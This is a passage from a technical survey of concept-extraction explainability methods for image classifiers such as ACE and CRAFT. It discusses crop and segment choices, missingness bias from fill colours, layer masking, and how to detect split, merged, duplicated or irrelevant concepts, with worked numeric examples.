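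Whether an object fits whole inside a crop depends on where it falls on the grid. With 64-pixel crops and a step of 51 pixels, neighbouring crops overlap by only 13 pixels. If the position of an object 40 pixels wide and high varies freely from photograph to photograph, it fits inside one crop about 24% of the time and is cut by the grid the rest of the time.

Because CRAFT uses one crop size for the whole run, it enlarges every crop by the same factor (3.5 for a 64-pixel crop of a 224-pixel image), whereas ACE's stretching evens out differences in size. With 64-pixel crops, a wheel 30 pixels wide appears as a medium-sized wheel with its surroundings, while a wheel 120 pixels wide appears only as pieces of tyre and hubcap. Small crops can pick out details that ACE tends to include in larger segments. For the English springer, a breed of dog, CRAFT's concepts included the eyes, the nose and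 the fluffy ears.

Pont and Garth deal with scale by using three grids, with 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 crops. If each grid spans a 224-pixel image, the crops are about 124, 86 and 66 pixels wide. This gives something like ACE's three resolutions, but requires 29 crops per image instead of 16.

Others have searched for a single good crop size. Before comparing CRAFT with another explanation method, *Cluster Paths* (2025) tries several combinations of crop size and number of concepts, scoring each on internal measures such as how redundant the concepts are. Even after this tuning, the top concepts for the class "Bald" were mostly backgrounds, such as yellow walls. This could reflect a real bias in the network, or it could come from the crops, since a square of plain wall is much easier to group than a square containing part of a head. For the class "Blond", CRAFT gave high importance to warm,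 yellow and pink colours, which had some independent support because the network did mistake some brown hair for blond.

### Splitting a concept at an earlier layer

Even with good crops, a concept can mix different parts of an object if the layer represents those parts similarly. A classifier has to separate its classes by the final layer, and the activations of images from the same class become more alike in later layers. In the last feature map, crops of a zebra's head and of its flank might both have the feature vector (5, 0), so no factorization could separate them. At an earlier layer, their vectors might be (4, 1) and (1, 4). CRAFT starts near the end of the network and goes back to an earlier layer when a concept is hard to understand, whereas ACE requires the user to choose one layer in advance.

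To split a concept, Fel and colleagues keep the 10% of crops that contain the most of it. They run these crops through the network again, up to the earlier layer, and apply NMF to the new activations. This produces sub-concepts, which they can split in the same way. With 16 crops from each of 500 images, they would keep 800 of the 8,000 crops.

The 10% cut-off is the same however common a concept is. If a concept appears in 40% of the crops, only the strongest quarter of its examples go on to the second round, and a sub-concept found mostly in weaker examples may disappear. The procedure also depends on somebody noticing that a concept is unclear, so a concept that looks clear stays whole even if the network treats its parts differently.

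Fel and colleagues tested the sub-concepts on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who do not. In the first task, participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Task | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Found the intruder among crops of a concept | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the intruder among crops of a sub-concept | 74.8% | 67.0% |
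| Chose the sub-concept as the better fit for a crop | 76.1% | 75.0% |

Sub-concepts made the intruder slightly easier to find, but the difference was statistically significant only for the non-experts (p = 0.043, against p = 0.18 for the experts). Participants in ACE's intruder test scored 99%, but the two results are not comparable because ACE had trimmed each concept to its most typical segments, and Fel and colleagues made their task harder by taking the intruder from the same class.

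In the second task, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which it fit better. About three quarters chose the sub-concept, and the preference was clear among both groups of participants (p < 0.001). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a sub-concept is a narrower selection of crops, which should resemble one another more than those in the full concept even if the split doesn't match any distinction the network makes. The intruder task better tests whether splitting helps people, and the gain there was about five percentage points.

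### Maps that locate a concept

The amounts in $U$ measure how much of a concept a crop contains but not where it is. Fel and colleagues therefore draw a separate heatmap, called a concept attribution map, for each concept. It shows which pixels affect the amount of that concept, rather than which pixels affect the class score. A photograph of a chain saw can have one map for the engine, another for the blade and a third for the jeans of the person holding it.

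One way to make such a map is to cover one part of the image at a time, solve the least-squares problem again and record how far the amount falls. This doesn't need the network's gradients, but it takes many passes through the network.

Gradient methods are faster but require calculating how the amounts change when the activations change. In the small example, with concept vectors (4, 0) and (0, 3), the amount of stripes is the stripes activation divided by 4, so raising that activation by 1 raises the amount by 0.25. There is no such simple formula when many concept vectors overlap and the amounts can't be negative. The solver then adjusts the amounts over many rounds, and tracing a gradient back through all of them would be slow.

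Fel and colleagues avoid this with implicit differentiation. The best amounts have to satisfy a known set of equations. If the activations shift slightly, the amounts must shift so that the equations still hold, and this determines the gradient without retracing the solver's steps. Combining this gradient with the network's own gradients shows how each pixel affects the amount of a concept. Any gradient-based heatmap method then works on concepts, including Grad-CAM, which Fel and colleagues used for their chain saw maps.

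By default, Xplique's plotting functions show only the parts of a concept's map above the 90th percentile. The bright area therefore covers about a tenth of the image whether the concept fills half of it or just a corner, so its size is a poor guide to the size of the concept.

### Usefulness to people

The husky-or-wolf task from the first section was one of three in a study of whether explanations help people predict what a network will do. The study followed a design that some of the same researchers had published in 2021. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's predictions and an explanation of each, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

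| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Fossil and modern leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

CRAFT was clearly the most useful method on the husky and wolf task, where it beat ACE even without the maps. On the leaf task, which is hard for anyone without training, it beat the best heatmaps by only 0.02.

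On the foxes, people who had seen CRAFT's concepts predicted the network's answer 52% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had seen no explanation. One possible reason is that the two species share nearly all of their parts, so knowing that the network responds to ears or fur does not help people guess which species it will predict.

The husky result is good evidence for CRAFT as a whole but provides little evidence about crops in particular. The groups were small, with 22 people seeing ACE's explanations and 32 seeing CRAFT's full ones. Besides using different regions from ACE, CRAFT replaces K-means with NMF and ranks concepts by Sobol indices, which measure how much the class score varies when the amounts of the concepts change at random. The study did not test CRAFT with segments or ACE with crops, which could have separated these effects.

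## Showing a cut-out region to the network without distorting its response

ACE surrounds a segment with grey, which produces its own activations, and the grouping step can't separate these from the segment's activations. Enlarging the segment also changes the activations, as does removing its surroundings.

### Fill colour and outline

Any fill colour affects a network that has learned to use colour. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) covered the main object in ImageNet photographs and had ResNet50 classify the results. When the fill was black, the network often classified prairie grouse as black grouse.

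ACE surrounds every segment with the same grey, but the amount of grey depends on the segment's shape. A circular segment covers 79% of the square around it, while a triangular one covers at most half. Two unrelated segments with a lot of grey around them could therefore have more similar activations than their contents justify.

The fill creates false edges where it meets the segment. For example, a 3×3 filter with the weights 1, 0 and −1 in each row responds where brightness drops from left to right. Suppose every row of a segment ends with the values 4, 5 and 6 in cells A, B and C. The fill has the value 0, which is what ACE's grey becomes after preprocessing.

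| | A | B | C (end of segment) | D (fill) | E (fill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter output | – | 3 × (4 − 6) = −6 | 3 × (5 − 0) = 15 | 3 × (6 − 0) = 18 | 0 |
| After ReLU | – | 0 | 15 | 18 | 0 |

The segment only gets brighter from left to right, so the activations of 15 and 18 come entirely from the fill. Similar activations all along the border trace the segment's outline.

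The outline of a masked object can be strong evidence for its class. When Balasubramanian and Feizi covered a pair of sunglasses exactly, they left a hole in the shape of sunglasses. To measure how much this helped the network, they also cut each mask into quarters and moved each quarter to the opposite corner, which destroys the shape but covers the same area. The results suggested that ResNet50 partly recognised classes with a distinctive shape, such as sunglasses and obelisks, from the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that class information in the mask's shape can also distort deletion tests, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still includes a separate test to control for this.

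A wheel's round outline is a real property of the wheel, but many SLIC outlines depend as much on the algorithm's grid as on the object. Cutting out regions along these outlines therefore gives the network shapes that were never in the photograph.

### Experiments on missingness bias

Missingness bias is the error caused by a network responding to whatever replaced the missing pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues measured it on 10,000 ImageNet images. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either in random order or starting with the most or least important.

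The researchers compared ResNet50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. For ResNet50, they painted the removed patches black. A vision transformer turns each patch into a separate token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, and its later layers accept any number of tokens. For ViT-S, they could therefore drop the removed patches' tokens without filling anything in.

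With half the patches removed at random, ResNet50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while ViT-S's predictions stayed spread over the classes. By the time a quarter of the image was gone, most of ResNet50's new predictions had little to do with the picture. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least important patches were removed first, so the loss of useful content can't be the main cause.

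Part of the gap comes from the type of network rather than the fill. When Jain and colleagues also painted patches black for ViT-S, it did worse than with dropped tokens but still much better than ResNet50.

Filling the patches with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel produced a similar bias. Blurring the patches reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise images that were blurred all over, so blurring doesn't really remove a patch's content. The bias also appeared in Inception-V3, the network that ACE explained, and when the researchers removed SLIC superpixels instead of squares.

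ACE's inputs may distort the network's response less than these results suggest. Scattered black squares look like a crossword, while ACE's grey forms a continuous area around one segment. Jain and colleagues also found a weaker bias with very large patches. They measured predictions, whereas concept extraction groups activations, so their results are only indirect evidence that the concepts are distorted.

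More recent work finds the same problem. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows masked images that ResNet50 misclassifies but transformers with dropped tokens classify correctly. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that transformers also have this problem if the patches are painted black. As they covered more of a brain scan, their network leaned more towards "healthy", even when they avoided the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be. They reduced the bias by adding a small correction to the network's class scores, but this can't help concept extraction because it doesn't change the activations at earlier layers.

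Dropping tokens is hard to apply to small segments. Jain and colleagues drop any patch that contains a removed pixel, so only patches wholly inside the segment remain. In a 224-pixel image, an average segment at ACE's finest setting is about 25 pixels wide. If it is square and randomly positioned, it contains one whole patch about 39% of the time and none otherwise. Keeping every patch the segment touches would avoid this but would also include some of the surroundings.

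### Changes in scale, aspect ratio and context

ACE stretches the rectangle around each segment to fit the network's square input. If the rectangle is 100 pixels wide and 50 high and the input is 300 × 300, a round wheel 40 pixels across becomes an ellipse 120 pixels wide and 240 high, and stripes at 45 degrees steepen to 63 degrees. Bianchi and colleagues warn that this stretching can put tall and wide images of the same concept in different clusters.

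Resizing can also erase a size difference that the network uses. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) deals with factory quality control, where the camera doesn't move and a hole may be normal at one size and a defect at another. If a segment that fits tightly around a 10-pixel hole and one that fits tightly around a 40-pixel hole are both enlarged to fill the input, they look almost the same. The grouping step may then put them together, although the network treats them differently in real photographs.

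Some things are also hard to recognise without their surroundings. In a satellite image, a chimney looks like a small grey circle with a long thin shadow. *Aperture* (2026), a method for such images, sets a separate crop width for each concept. For chimneys at coal and other thermal power plants, it uses 512 pixels, or about 256 metres, which is enough to include the boiler buildings and ducts beside them. According to the paper, this width was assigned rather than found to be best by testing. A wider crop makes the chimney easier to identify, but the resulting concept may be "power plant" instead of "chimney".

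### Realistic fills and retraining

A generative model can fill the empty area with realistic content, which is known as inpainting. This avoids grey areas and false edges but may restore what was removed. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog with its snout masked, where the most likely completion is another snout.

The risk is greater in concept extraction, where only the region remains and the model has to generate everything else. Given a patch of zebra skin, a good model would probably paint a zebra around it. The network's activations would then represent a whole zebra, and regions showing the skin, the head and the legs could all end up in one group.

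Another option is to retrain the network on images with missing patches. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with half of the patches removed, and it became much less sensitive to black squares. But the retrained network's concepts may differ from those of the original.

### Layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi's own remedy, layer masking, works on the original network. It carries a mask through the layers alongside the image, so that the network processes only the region:

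1. It sets every value outside the region to zero.
2. It gives each empty cell next to the region the average of its neighbours inside the region. It repeats this, working outwards, until the new border is at least as wide as the layer's filter. This is called neighbour padding.
3. It applies the convolution.
4. It updates the mask, keeping each output position where the filter touched at least one cell of the region. The next layer starts again from step 1.
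5. At global average pooling, it averages over the kept positions only. If a region keeps 4 of 49 positions and a channel has the value 5 at each, the ordinary average would be 0.4, while the masked average is 5.

In the example above, neighbour padding puts a 6 in cells D and E. The filter's output at C becomes 3 × (5 − 6) = −3, and at D it becomes 3 × (6 − 6) = 0. After ReLU both are zero, so the false edge is gone. The region can also stay at its original size and position, which avoids the distortions of resizing.

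To test the method, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed a growing share of each image in random order and averaged ResNet50's accuracy over all shares, from nothing to everything. They repeated this with other networks:

| Network and regions removed | Black fill | Grey fill | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, 16 × 16 patches | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| ResNet50, SLIC superpixels | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
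| ResNet50 trained with grey areas, SLIC superpixels | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet, SLIC superpixels | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

Layer masking helped the standard ResNet50 a great deal, especially with scattered patches. Neighbour padding accounts for most of the gain. Averaged over several ways of choosing regions, grey fill scored 0.44 and layer masking 0.56, but layer masking with zeros in place of neighbour padding scored only 0.45.

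The last two networks did better with grey because their training images had included grey areas. It helps to know how a network was trained before choosing a fill. Even these networks used the shape of the mask for some classes, such as sunglasses for the retrained ResNet50.

The choice of fill also affects which regions seem important. LIME, a common explanation method, hides random sets of regions and estimates how much each region contributes to the score. Balasubramanian and Feizi used it to find the 20 most important of about 200 superpixels per image, then painted those 20 grey. Accuracy fell to 41% when LIME had hidden regions with layer masking, and to 57% when it had used grey fill. LIME therefore found regions that mattered more when it used layer masking, even though the test itself used grey fill.

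When a region's outline is accurate, neighbour padding can erase its shape. For example, a tyre may no longer look round because the padding continues its colours outwards. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* therefore starts masking only after the first convolutional layer.

### Crops, tiles and native size

The square crops that Fel and colleagues use in CRAFT need no fill but still have to be enlarged. Posada-Moreno and colleagues avoid enlargement by cutting the image into a grid of squares and repeating one square in rows and columns until it fills the input. With a four-by-four grid, a pinhole appears 16 times at its original size. This tiling creates seams, but they are usually milder than the edge of a grey fill. If the three cells in the worked example formed a complete tile, the values would run 4, 5, 6, 4, 5, 6, and the filter would give 3 on each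 side of the seam instead of 15 and 18. The repetition could still look like a texture that the original image didn't have.

They report better results than ACE on three industrial datasets. But their method also differs from ACE in how it selects and clusters regions, so the comparison can't show how much tiling contributed.

Bianchi and colleagues pass crops of any shape through the network at their native size, which preserves scale and aspect ratio. This is possible because convolutional filters can slide over an image of any size, and averaging over positions always gives a feature vector of the same length.

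Very small crops remain a problem. A 64-pixel crop gives ResNet50 a final feature map of only 2 × 2 positions, compared with 7 × 7 for a full image. Convolutional layers normally surround their input with a border of zeros, and all four positions lie next to that border. The zeros act much like a grey fill, so they bring back some of the distortion that crops were meant to avoid.

### Checks on the extracted groups

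The most direct check is to change the fill colour and extract the concepts again. Jain and colleagues did something similar with LIME, using eight colours. For ResNet50, the regions that LIME ranked highest with different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

To check whether the fill distorts the concepts, a user can match each group from the grey run with the most similar group from a black or white run and compute their Jaccard similarity, counting regions instead of area. Two groups of 40 that share 30 regions score 30 / 50 = 0.6. K-means can return different groups even when the fill stays the same, so the user can also repeat the grey run with new starting centres for comparison. If changing the fill alters the groups clearly more than changing the starting centres does, the fill is distorting the concepts.

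To test the influence of outlines, the user can keep each segment's outline but replace its contents with pixels from a random photograph. If the segments from one group still cluster together, the grouping probably depended on their outlines or the amount of fill around them.

A third check uses the predicted classes. Sridhar and colleagues, following earlier work, measure missingness bias as

$$D = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

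where $p_c$ is the share of complete images that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after random parts have been removed. If a network calls half of the complete scans healthy and 80% of the masked ones, $D$ is about 0.19, while 0 would mean no shift. The measure suits random removal better than single segments, since a wheel without its car should change the prediction. With segments, it is more useful to compare the predictions under different fills and look for a surge in classes like crossword puzzle.

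For crops, the user can instead show the same regions at two sizes, with and without a margin of their surroundings, to see which groups depend on how the regions were presented.

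## Split, duplicated, merged and irrelevant concepts

The choice of regions, the fill around them and the number of concepts all affect the list that a user finally reads. Four faults can appear in that list:

| Fault | Definition | What the user sees | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split concept | The network treats a pattern as a unit, but the method returns it as several concepts | Groups that show pieces or varieties of one thing | Merge the groups and see whether the predictions change |
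| Duplicated concept | Several returned concepts each show the same complete pattern | Groups that a person would give the same name | Extract again with another segment or crop size |
| Merged concept | The network treats several patterns differently, but the method returns them as one concept | A group whose examples fall into two types or have nothing obvious in common | Ask for more concepts or use an earlier layer |
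| Irrelevant concept | The concept has no effect on the class score being explained | Often a tidy group of background regions | Remove the concept and measure the score |

Each definition compares the list of concepts with what the network does. A user can suspect a fault from the pictures, but has to run the network to confirm it.

### Split concepts

SLIC can split a concept because it cuts along colour edges. For example, in most photographs of a white police van with a blue stripe, SLIC will probably separate the stripe from the white panels. The two kinds of segment will form separate clusters if their activations differ enough. The network may have learned white with a blue stripe as one pattern, but few segments will show the whole pattern.

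A colour edge doesn't always split a concept, because K-means puts the pieces on either side in the same cluster if their activations are similar. Li and colleagues show a jersey cut in two. This is a bad segment, but not necessarily a split concept, since the picture doesn't show whether the two halves ended up in different clusters.

Crops can split a concept when they are smaller than the object. CRAFT returned the eyes, nose and ears of the English springer as separate concepts. This is useful detail if the network responds to those parts separately, but a split concept if the network responds to the dog's face as a whole. Photographers also tend to center their subjects, so a fixed grid can cut many objects in roughly the same places. The pieces then form tidy groups that look like real parts.

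The grouping step can split a concept even when the regions are good. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) examined principal component analysis (PCA), which describes activations with a set of perpendicular directions. Treating each direction as a concept split colourful basketball shirts into several concepts and the golden retriever's nose into two. Red and blue shirts may activate different channels, in which case no single direction fits both. Their own method allows a concept to be a subspace with several dimensions, and it put the shirts in one concept.

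Those results are pictures from a few classes, but the same three researchers later measured the effect. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), they counted how many concepts each method needed to account for half of a class's final-layer weight vector. Averaged over ten ImageNet classes, PCA needed 146.7 concepts and their method needed 4.8. They concluded that PCA splits single concepts into many.

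Some of that gap comes from counting each multidimensional concept as one. The concepts had 44.2 dimensions on average, so 4.8 of them contain about 212 directions, more than PCA used. A method that groups directions will return a shorter list whether or not the network treats each group as a unit. The result therefore shows that PCA's list is much too long to read, but it is weaker evidence that PCA split real units.

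The experiment also compared grouping methods, not ways of choosing regions. Bianchi and colleagues argue that segments and crops both split concepts because neither is chosen according to where the network responds. This is plausible, but they don't count how often it happens. Fel and colleagues also give no measurement for their claim that Zhang and colleagues' method treats grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts.

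### Duplicated concepts

Two of the concepts that Bianchi and colleagues extracted for the traffic light class showed the body of a traffic light at different levels of zoom. A person would give both the same name. The network may also treat them alike, but their concept vectors differ because close and distant views activate somewhat different channels.

ACE can produce duplicate concepts because it segments images at three sizes. A coarse segment might contain a whole traffic light, and a fine one only its red lamp and some of the casing. ACE enlarges the segments before passing them to the network, so the light appears at different zoom levels. CRAFT uses a single crop size but can still produce duplicates, because a nearby traffic light fills the crop and a distant one appears small.

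Duplicate concepts make the list longer and harder to use. Bianchi and colleagues asked 216 people to match an image to one of three groups of pictures. People scored 95% with the researchers' own concepts and 69% with CRAFT's. The researchers suggest that CRAFT may have returned overlapping concepts when asked for ten, which would leave people choosing between two groups that both looked right. They also suggest that CRAFT's crops were noisier, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

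Researchers can count duplicates by clustering similar concepts. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) does this for a method whose concepts are words, such as the labels a person might give an image. It clusters the words by meaning and counts how many clusters the 25 most active concepts of each class cover. The median was 16 clusters, and it fell to 9 without the part of the method that controls each concept's contribution. A user of ACE or CRAFT could cluster concept vectors in the same way, although two vectors can be close without being duplicates.

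### Merged concepts

*Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (2023) gives an example of a merged concept. One concept vector for the police van class responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. Clustering the images that activated it produced two vectors, one for the graphics of the police logo and one for dog fur. Someone who had seen only the vehicle pictures would have called the original concept "van" without knowing that it also responded to dog paws.

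Segments merge patterns when they are too large or when an object has the same colour as its background. Crops merge patterns that nearly always occur side by side, such as a dog's paw and the ground under it, because NMF then has little information to separate them. Late layers can also merge patterns, so CRAFT goes back to an earlier layer when a concept is unclear.

Users can introduce this fault themselves by cleaning up duplicates. Suppose a network has two channels and the method returns a smoke concept with the vector (0.8, 0.6) and a cloud concept with the vector (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length one, so their cosine similarity is

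$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.96.$$

The two concepts look like duplicates. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, offer an option to merge concepts above 0.85. But their effect depends on the weights that each class gives the channels:

| Concept | Vector | Effect on "mountain", weights (1, 1) | Effect on "volcano", weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Cloud | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | −0.2 |
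| Merged (average) | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0 |

Smoke and cloud are interchangeable for the mountain class, so merging them loses nothing there. But smoke raises the volcano score and cloud lowers it. An image with ten units of smoke scores 2 for volcano, while one with ten units of cloud scores −2. The merged concept has no effect on the volcano score, so a user would conclude that the network ignores both.

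Low similarity doesn't show that two concepts have different effects either. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0, but each raises the mountain score by 1. Similarity is useful for finding pairs to test, but not sufficient for deciding whether to merge them.

### The number of concepts

K-means and NMF return as many concepts as the user requests. Requesting too many splits patterns that belong together, and requesting too few merges distinct ones.

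Users can't determine the right number of concepts from the fit to the data, because the best possible fit never gets worse when they add a concept. Choosing the number that gives the most uniform groups has a similar problem, since splitting a varied group usually produces two groups that are each more uniform. Bianchi and colleagues choose the number this way, but their merging step can undo some of the splits.

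Increasing the number of concepts can change the existing ones as well as add new ones. Take three crops with the feature vectors (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4), where the first channel responds to stripes and the second to grass. With one concept, NMF's best vector points along (1, 1), a mixture of stripes and grass. With two, NMF replaces the mixture with (1, 0) for stripes and (0, 1) for grass. A user who compares runs with 10 and 11 concepts may therefore find that several of the original ten have changed.

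The right number of concepts also depends on the network. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, five concepts accounted for 89% of the weight vector for the beach wagon class in one ResNet50, but only 49% in another ResNet50 trained with a different procedure.

Methods also differ in how broad their concepts are. According to *ConceptScope* (2025), a segment-based method typically finds broad concepts such as "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky". The paper's own method uses a sparse autoencoder (a small network trained to describe activations with a few concepts from a large set) and separates commercial airplanes, military aircraft and jets. Either list could suit a particular user, but they can't both match the distinctions the network makes equally well.

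### Three ocean surfaces

Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as three concepts, all with similarly high TCAV scores. A person could call all three "ocean". The researchers left open whether the network represents the surfaces differently or whether the concepts could be combined, so the case is hard to classify.

ACE's segmentation and clustering, rather than anything in the network, could have produced the three groups. ACE cuts each image into 145 segments, so if the sea fills half of every picture, 50 images supply about 3,600 sea segments. That is half of all the segments, enough to fill 12 of the 25 clusters at average size. K-means can often reduce the total squared distance more by splitting a large, varied set of sea segments than by giving a separate centre to something small, like a ship's funnel.

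A simple test is to change the number of clusters and see whether the boundaries move. Suppose one number describes how the network represents each surface, from 1 for calm to 9 for wavy. In one network the surfaces are spread evenly, and in another they form two clumps:

| Clusters requested | Evenly spread: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | Two clumps: 1, 2, 3 and 7, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1–4 and 5–9 | 1–3 and 7–9 |
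| 3 | 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 | 1, 2–3 and 7–9 |

When the user asks for three clusters, the boundary between 4 and 5 disappears if the surfaces are evenly spread. K-means drew that boundary because it had to put one somewhere. If the surfaces form two clumps, the boundary between 3 and 7 stays and the extra cluster divides one of the clumps. A boundary that stays is evidence that the network's activations contain the distinction, but the boundary could also come from the photographs if the collection happens to contain very calm and very wavy seas and nothing in between.

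Even a real gap in the activations doesn't show that the class score depends on it. The similar TCAV scores don't help much, because they ignore the size of a concept's effect. If a class has the weights (2, −1), moving along (0.8, 0.6) raises its score by 1.0 and moving along (0.6, 0.8) raises it by 0.4. Both concepts would get the maximum TCAV score, although one has two and a half times the effect of the other.

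Vielhaben and colleagues (2022) used the same method to extract five police van concepts from each of two classifiers. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the method found separate concepts for the van's livery (its painted markings) and its windows. In ResNet50, it found one concept covering both. The networks may represent vans differently. But the method also found a concept for the emergency lights in ResNet50 and not in VGG16, so the limit of five could have forced the livery and windows together. Extracting a sixth concept from ResNet50 would help to distinguish these explanations.

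### Unused concepts and surprising concepts

People call two kinds of concepts "irrelevant": unused concepts, which have no effect on the class score, and surprising concepts, which affect the score but aren't part of the object. Only unused concepts are a fault of the method. Surprising ones are often the most valuable results, since they can reveal a bias.

In ACE's results, the network used the basketball jerseys, which was surprising, but not the asphalt under police vans. Bianchi and colleagues report that salad and fries were important for ResNet50's cheeseburger class, although a cheeseburger doesn't have to come with either. A user who deleted every concept that isn't part of a burger would hide the network's reliance on salad and fries.

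Segmentation and cropping both produce unused concepts because they cover the background as thoroughly as the object. Uniform backgrounds such as a street or a clear sky also easily form tidy groups, and ACE's filter keeps them because they are common.

Vielhaben and colleagues found that some backgrounds matter little. For VGG16's police van class, the average relevance was 8.0 for livery, 7.8 for windows and 3.7 for tyres, but only 0.5 for the street and 0.3 for buildings. The two backgrounds together made up about 4% of the total. For ResNet50, sky and other background scored 0.02. Their method still returned these concepts, so extracting concepts from the network's own feature maps doesn't keep out irrelevant ones, although measuring relevance afterwards does reveal them.

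When the same researchers explained how a network recognises the attribute "male" in photographs of celebrities, they described two background concepts as irrelevant. But one had an average relevance of −0.8, larger in magnitude than the hairline's 0.5, so it appears to have counted against the attribute rather than having no effect.

An average near zero can also be misleading. If a street raises the score by 2 in half the images and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average relevance is 0, even though it affects every prediction. It is safer to check the size of the effect in each image before calling a concept unused.

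### Four checks, in order

**Trying other segment or crop sizes** is the first check because it tests the regions directly. A CRAFT user who started with 64-pixel crops could repeat the extraction with 96 and 128 pixels, and an ACE user could run each of the three resolutions separately. If eyes, nose and ears become one face concept when the crops get larger, the small crops may have split it. But larger crops also merge neighbouring patterns, so the change alone doesn't show which version is right. Changing the fill at the same time would make the result harder to interpret.

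To compare two runs, the user has to match their concepts. *CPG-PAD* (2026), a paper on detecting fake faces shown to face recognition systems, describes pairing the concepts one to one so that their total similarity is as high as possible. Across three settings of the method, the average similarity was 97.1% for the top 5 concepts, 93.7% for the top 10 and 84.4% for all 15, compared with 5.5% for random vectors. The last five must therefore have averaged about 66%, so some concepts were much less stable than the overall average suggests. One-to-one pairing can also miss a split, because only one of the two halves is paired with the original concept, so poorly matched concepts are worth a closer look.

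Repeating the extraction with different random seeds shows how much of the concept list depends on chance. Fel and colleagues report little variation between CRAFT runs but warn that nothing guarantees a unique solution. This check is informative only if the seed affects the calculation, which it did not in *CPG-PAD* because the method always started from the same point.

In their comparison of extraction methods, Fel and colleagues ran a stronger version of the check by repeating the extraction on different subsets of the images. K-means and NMF were the most stable, while PCA was highly unstable. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) treats the instability of sparse autoencoders between training runs as a basic problem, but *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that their most heavily used concepts were almost unchanged across five runs.

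Stability across runs rules out chance but not systematic mistakes. For example, a fixed grid can mistakenly split a face into the same pieces in every run, so the pieces are stable even though the split is wrong.

**Merging two concepts and measuring the predictions.** This check comes closest to the definition of a split concept. Suppose an image has activations $a$, with an amount $u_1$ of the concept $v_1$ and an amount $u_2$ of the concept $v_2$. The user replaces both concepts with their average, $\bar{v}$, and leaves everything else alone:

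$$a' = a - u_1 v_1 - u_2 v_2 + (u_1 + u_2)\,\bar{v}.$$

The network then finishes its computation from $a'$. For an image with ten units of smoke and no cloud, the activations change from (8, 6) to (7, 7). The mountain score stays at 14, but the volcano score falls from 2 to 0, so the two concepts should stay separate.

The test images should include some with only one of the two concepts. If an image has equal amounts of both, the formula changes nothing, even if the network treats them differently. The user should also record the scores for several classes, since two concepts can be interchangeable for one class but not for another. Merging two unrelated concepts, such as wheels and sky, indicates roughly how large a meaningful change would be.

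K-means doesn't give an amount for each concept, but the user can shift an image's activations by the difference between two cluster centres. For the ocean concepts, this would move the activations for a calm sea towards those for a wavy one. If no class score changes noticeably, the distinction doesn't affect the network's output and the user can combine the groups. If the scores do change, the network uses the distinction, even if people would call both groups "ocean".

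Counts of how many images contain each concept should use new images, because a concept may look convincing on the images that produced it but not on others. Vielhaben and colleagues found that ACE's police van concepts looked coherent on training images but appeared in only a fraction of the test images, where it was hard to see what the examples had in common. They suspected that the concepts didn't generalise well. Their evidence was a random selection of images from one class, so it doesn't show how often ACE has this problem.

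Counting how often two concepts occur together can also help explain a suspected split. If two jersey concepts appear next to each other in 45 of 50 images, they are probably pieces of the same jersey. If calm and wavy sea each appear in 20 images but only twice in the same one, they are probably varieties of one thing. Using larger regions may merge the pieces, but it won't merge the varieties. To merge those, the user needs fewer concepts or a method that allows a concept to have several dimensions.

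## Regions drawn by a separate vision model

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a neural network that Meta released in 2023, can segment an image at several levels of detail, as ACE requires. It outputs masks, each of which marks the pixels that belong to one thing. From one photograph, it can return separate masks for a car, the car's door and the window in that door. SAM learned to outline objects partly from masks that people drew, and it needs no list of categories. It uses far more computation than SLIC.

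SAM's masks tend to follow the edges of things that people would point to. But SAM doesn't use the classifier being explained, so the classifier may not separate the same things.

### HU-MCD

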